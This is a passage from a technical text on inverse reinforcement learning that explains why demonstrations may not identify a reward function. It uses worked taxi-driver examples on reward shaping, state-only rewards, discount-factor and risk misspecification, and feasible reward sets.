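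A sampler based on soft values could also sample the latent features of a deep GP. Given the features, the rewards have a Gaussian prior, so the sampler could propose soft values and features together without planning. It would have to factorise the reward kernel for each new set of features, and the separate peaks of a deep GP posterior would still be hard to explore. QVIRL avoids this problem by fitting one set of positions in its learned space, so it represents uncertainty about values and rewards but not about which features determine their correlations.

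## What demonstrations cannot settle, however good the inference

Better samplers and variational methods bring an approximate posterior closer to the exact one, but even the exact posterior may not identify the demonstrator's reward. Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them. The likelihood can also be a wrong model of the demonstrator, and then more data concentrate the posterior on a wrong reward.

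### Any value function gives a reward that fits

Suppose we know the demonstrator's policy exactly, as if from infinitely many demonstrations. In the maximum causal entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The policy determines only the first term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function at all. Choose any number V(s) for each state and calculate the rewards from the formula. Then

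log Σ exp( r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ) = log Σ π(a | s) exp V(s) = V(s)

because the action probabilities add up to one. The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1, and the resulting policy is π. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one soft value for each state.

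For example, suppose a taxi driver spends each hour either at the airport or in the centre. Wherever the driver is now, there is an 80% chance of choosing the airport for the next hour. Let γ be 0.9 and set the soft value of the centre to 0. The table shows the rewards that follow from three choices of V(airport):

| Current place and choice | V(airport) = 0 | V(airport) = 1.54 | V(airport) = 10 |
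|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, stay | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.78 |
| Airport, go to the centre | −1.61 | −0.07 | 8.39 |
| Centre, go to the airport | −0.22 | −1.61 | −9.22 |
| Centre, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

All three columns produce the same 80%. If V(airport) is 0, the driver likes choosing the airport, and if it is 1.54, the driver likes being there. If it is 10, leaving the airport brings a large reward, but the driver usually stays because returning brings an even larger penalty.

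The columns differ by reward shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. Along a path, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), so the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. Ng and others showed in 1999 that shaping doesn't change the optimal policy in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

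Exact Bayesian inference doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the four rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even if we know the policy perfectly, so that watching the driver for longer would tell us nothing more, the posterior for V(airport) − V(centre) has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.74. If the prior standard deviation is 3, the posterior standard deviation is 2.2.

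### Rewards that depend only on the state

Levine and colleagues state in their GPIRL paper that a complete stochastic policy uniquely determines the reward. This seems to contradict the theorem, but GPIRL's rewards depend only on the state. In the table, only the middle column gives both choices in each place the same reward. Requiring this means that

log(0.8 / 0.2) = 0.9 × ( V(airport) − V(centre) )

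so the difference in value must be 1.54, and an hour at the airport is worth 1.54 more than an hour in the centre. We can still add the same constant to both rewards, which is harmless as long as the driver's choices can't change how long the process lasts.

The restriction to state-only rewards is also testable. If the driver chose the airport 80% of the time from the airport but only 60% from the centre, no such reward would reproduce the policy exactly.

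GPIRL's claim comes from *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010). In that paper's model, costs depend only on the state, and the controller sets next-state probabilities directly, with a penalty for departing from the system's uncontrolled behavior. The optimal probability of each next state is proportional to its uncontrolled probability times the exponential of its value. Comparing the probabilities of two next states therefore reveals the difference between their values.

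In an ordinary MDP, the available actions may give the demonstrator only limited control over the next state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The maximum entropy policy then chooses actions uniformly at random regardless of the state rewards, so it reveals nothing about them.

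Cao and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state offers a choice between them. A map on which junctions and roads strictly alternate fails this test, because no state offers a choice between a junction and a road. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward of every junction and subtract 10 from that of every road without changing the policy.

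With random transitions, the same condition works if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. Objectworld meets this requirement, since each interior cell has five actions and five possible next cells. So in Objectworld, where GPIRL did well, enough data would have determined the state rewards up to a constant.

### Several environments, discount factors or deadlines

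Observing behaviour under the same reward but different conditions can remove the ambiguity in state-action rewards. Suppose a second taxi driver has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. This driver would choose the airport 80%, 68% or 7% of the time under the table's three columns, so their choices would show which column is right. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough, meaning that a certain set of linear equations has only trivial solutions.

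The equations also have to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward. Suppose we already know the first driver's policy. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, about 30 choices by the second driver are enough to estimate the difference in value with a standard error of 1. With 0.9 and 0.89, we would need about 60,000. We also have to know both discount factors and be sure that the drivers want the same things.

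A deadline can do the same within one environment, because the demonstrator behaves differently as it approaches. If the taxi driver's shift ends after the next choice, only the immediate rewards matter, and the chance of choosing the airport is 80%, 50% or 0.05% under the three columns. Kim and colleagues study deterministic environments in which every state and action is reachable from every other. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, the policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists studying mice design mazes in which the mice can remain still.

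The deadline helps identify the reward only if the reward stays the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for rewards that may change at every step, where the soft values are arbitrary at every step before the end. It uses priors to choose among the possible rewards, favouring sparse or low-rank ones.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

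In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. This adds another ambiguity, because the policy depends only on the expected reward of each action. They prove that the maximum causal entropy policy and the Boltzmann policy each determine the reward only up to shaping and any redistribution of reward among next states that preserves the expectation.

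The mountain pass that is clear half of the time is an example. Suppose that the road authority improves it so that it is clear 90% of the time. The first row of the table shows the driver's true rewards:

| Reward when clear | Reward when blocked | Expected reward, clear 50% | Expected reward, clear 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | −4 | 0.8 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 100 | −108 | −4 | 79.2 |

No record of choices at the old pass can distinguish between these rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. Their theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. But treating "clear" and "blocked" as separate states with their own rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity here, because the driver has no action that leads to one without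 risking the other.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the aim is only to find an optimal policy for the original environment, because every reward in the set has the same optimal policies. Other kinds of data can also reduce the ambiguity, such as people's comparisons of short pieces of behaviour. Suppose the chance of preferring one piece to another follows the exponential rule. If a person prefers a particular step to nothing 73% of the time, its reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough of these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. This result depends on the exact form of the noise, because comparisons without errors reveal only the order of preference. Gleave and Toyer note that making such comparisons takes more mental effort from the user.

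### When the demonstrator does not follow the model

All these theorems assume that the demonstrator behaves according to the model. Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold perfectly, since people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses this misspecification together with partial identifiability.

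An incorrect discount factor is enough to distort the inferred reward. Suppose a driver can take a local fare worth 4 now or queue for an airport fare worth 10 that arrives five steps later. With γ = 0.8, the airport fare is worth 3.28 now, so the driver takes the local fare 67% of the time. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.95 would conclude from the same choices that the airport fare is worth only 4.2. If the driver could then choose between the airport fare and another worth 6, both available immediately, the analyst would expect the driver to favor the other fare, but the driver would usually take the airport fare.

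Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose one road always takes 20 minutes and another takes 10 or 30 with equal probability. A driver who dislikes uncertainty takes the steady road 90% of the time. If the reward is minus the travel time, the likelihood depends only on the average time, which is the same for both roads, so the model predicts an even split. Matching the driver's choices would require adding a bonus of log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the steady road's reward, and the bonus would wrongly remain if that road became unpredictable too.

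In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages. They look for rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. Their policy maximises a risk measure that the researcher chooses in advance, usually one that focuses on the worst 5% of outcomes. This allows for more kinds of demonstrator, but the researcher still has to choose the right attitude to risk.

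Some incorrect models do little harm. Dvijotham and Todorov tested their method on demonstrations from an ordinary optimal policy, which does not follow their model. With exact visit frequencies, the recovered policy had a cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. The demonstrator still planned competently for the costs the method was trying to infer. The discount and risk examples are worse because the demonstrator evaluates outcomes differently than the model assumes.

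### Sets of feasible rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each demonstrator's return is at most a stated amount ε below the best possible, without using a probability model of mistakes. The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with all of these limits. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, which can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

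For example, suppose a demonstrator takes route 1 on 80% of trips, route 2 on 20% and route 3 never, with ε = 0.1. To fix the scale, the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are feasible because the demonstrator averages 0.46, which is only 0.04 below the best route. Rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are ruled out because the loss would be 0.16, which exceeds ε. Equal rewards for all three routes are feasible whatever the demonstrator does, so the method still needs a rule for choosing a useful reward from the feasible set.

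A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if ε is smaller than the share of their time spent on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators did not visit, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators did visit. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.002. This is strict, although rewards on this scale are also small. The researchers also prove that enough varied demonstrators can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

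They compare this approach with a maximum entropy method that gives each demonstrator a reliability based on their ε. They construct data sets for which the feasible set is almost exactly right but the maximum entropy estimate has an error that doesn't shrink. Pooling demonstrations can go wrong when, for example, one reliable driver takes route 1 and 99 unreliable drivers take route 2. If the likelihood multiplies rewards by 5 for the reliable driver and by 0.5 for the others, the 99 outweigh the one, and the fitted reward favours route 2. The likelihood treats the unreliable drivers' mistakes as independent, so their agreement counts as strong evidence. If the reliable driver has ε = 0, no reward in the feasible set makes route 2 better than route 1.

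These results are worst cases, so they don't mean that maximum entropy IRL usually fails in this way. The feasible-set method also needs a value for ε. If this limit is too small, the method excludes the true reward, and if it is too large, the set may be too wide to be useful.

### Can a flexible prior and wider demonstrations solve this?

One well-supported reply is that priors and varied data make the remaining set of rewards small enough in practice. Different environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, and the negative demonstrations of Lee and colleagues provide information about low-reward states that experts avoid. Features also narrow the set. The Pittsburgh model has 22 weights for over 300,000 states, so it can't represent most of the shaped rewards that would fit equally well.

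But a flexible reward loses part of this advantage, because it can represent more of those alternatives, and it can also represent the demonstrator's mistakes as preferences. Suppose a driver cares only about time, with a reward of −1 per minute, and wrongly believes that a 5-minute bridge takes 15 minutes. The alternative takes 10 minutes, so the driver uses the bridge on only 0.7% of trips. A reward based only on true travel time predicts that the driver will use the bridge on at least half of trips, and this poor fit is a sign that something is wrong. A nonlinear reward that can identify the bridge from its features fits the data perfectly by giving the bridge an extra penalty of 10. A navigation system based on this reward would keep the driver off the bridge, even though the bridge would save 5 minutes.

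Neither more trips by the same driver nor a test on held-out trips would expose the error, because the driver makes the same mistake in those too. This kind of absorption happened in Google Maps, where a learned correction for one road in Nottingham cancelled an error in the map data. Latent features could make the problem harder to notice, because the model can learn a feature that marks the situations where the driver is wrong.

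Demonstrations from a wider range of situations help if they vary the cause of the mistake. If the driver starts using the bridge once a sign shows its true crossing time, the earlier avoidance must have come from a false belief. The analyst would still need a model that includes beliefs as well as rewards. With a flexible reward alone, the analyst could treat the sign as another feature and conclude that the driver likes bridges with signs.

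### What uncertainty about the reward can protect against

These problems matter most when we use inferred preferences to predict or guide behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Economists estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. That prediction depends on choosing the right preferences from all those that explain the old behaviour, because the others may imply different responses to the new taxes.

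A posterior can show this kind of ambiguity. For the mountain pass, suppose the rewards for clear and blocked have independent Gaussian priors with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, and that we know from the driver's choices that the two rewards average −4. If the pass becomes clear 90% of the time, its expected reward has a posterior mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.8. The true value, 0.8, is within two standard deviations of that mean. An automated planner could be designed to ask the driver before ruling out the pass when the standard deviation is this large, which it couldn't do with only a point estimate of −4.

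The protection fails when the model of the demonstrator is wrong. In the example with the delayed airport fare, 1,000 choices would give a posterior centred near 4.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The posterior would be so narrow that the planner would not ask, even though the true value of 10 is more than 60 standard deviations away. Calibration tests on simulated demonstrators might not reveal the error, because those demonstrators have the discount factor that the model assumes.

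Treating the discount factor as unknown would restore some of the uncertainty. The same choices fit a fare worth 4.2 with γ = 0.95, 10 with γ = 0.8, or 19.5 with γ = 0.7, and a posterior over both quantities would include all three combinations. The analyst could do the same for attitudes to risk or false beliefs about travel times, but would have to think of them first. Each addition gives the model another way to explain the same choices, so the demonstrations constrain the reward less.
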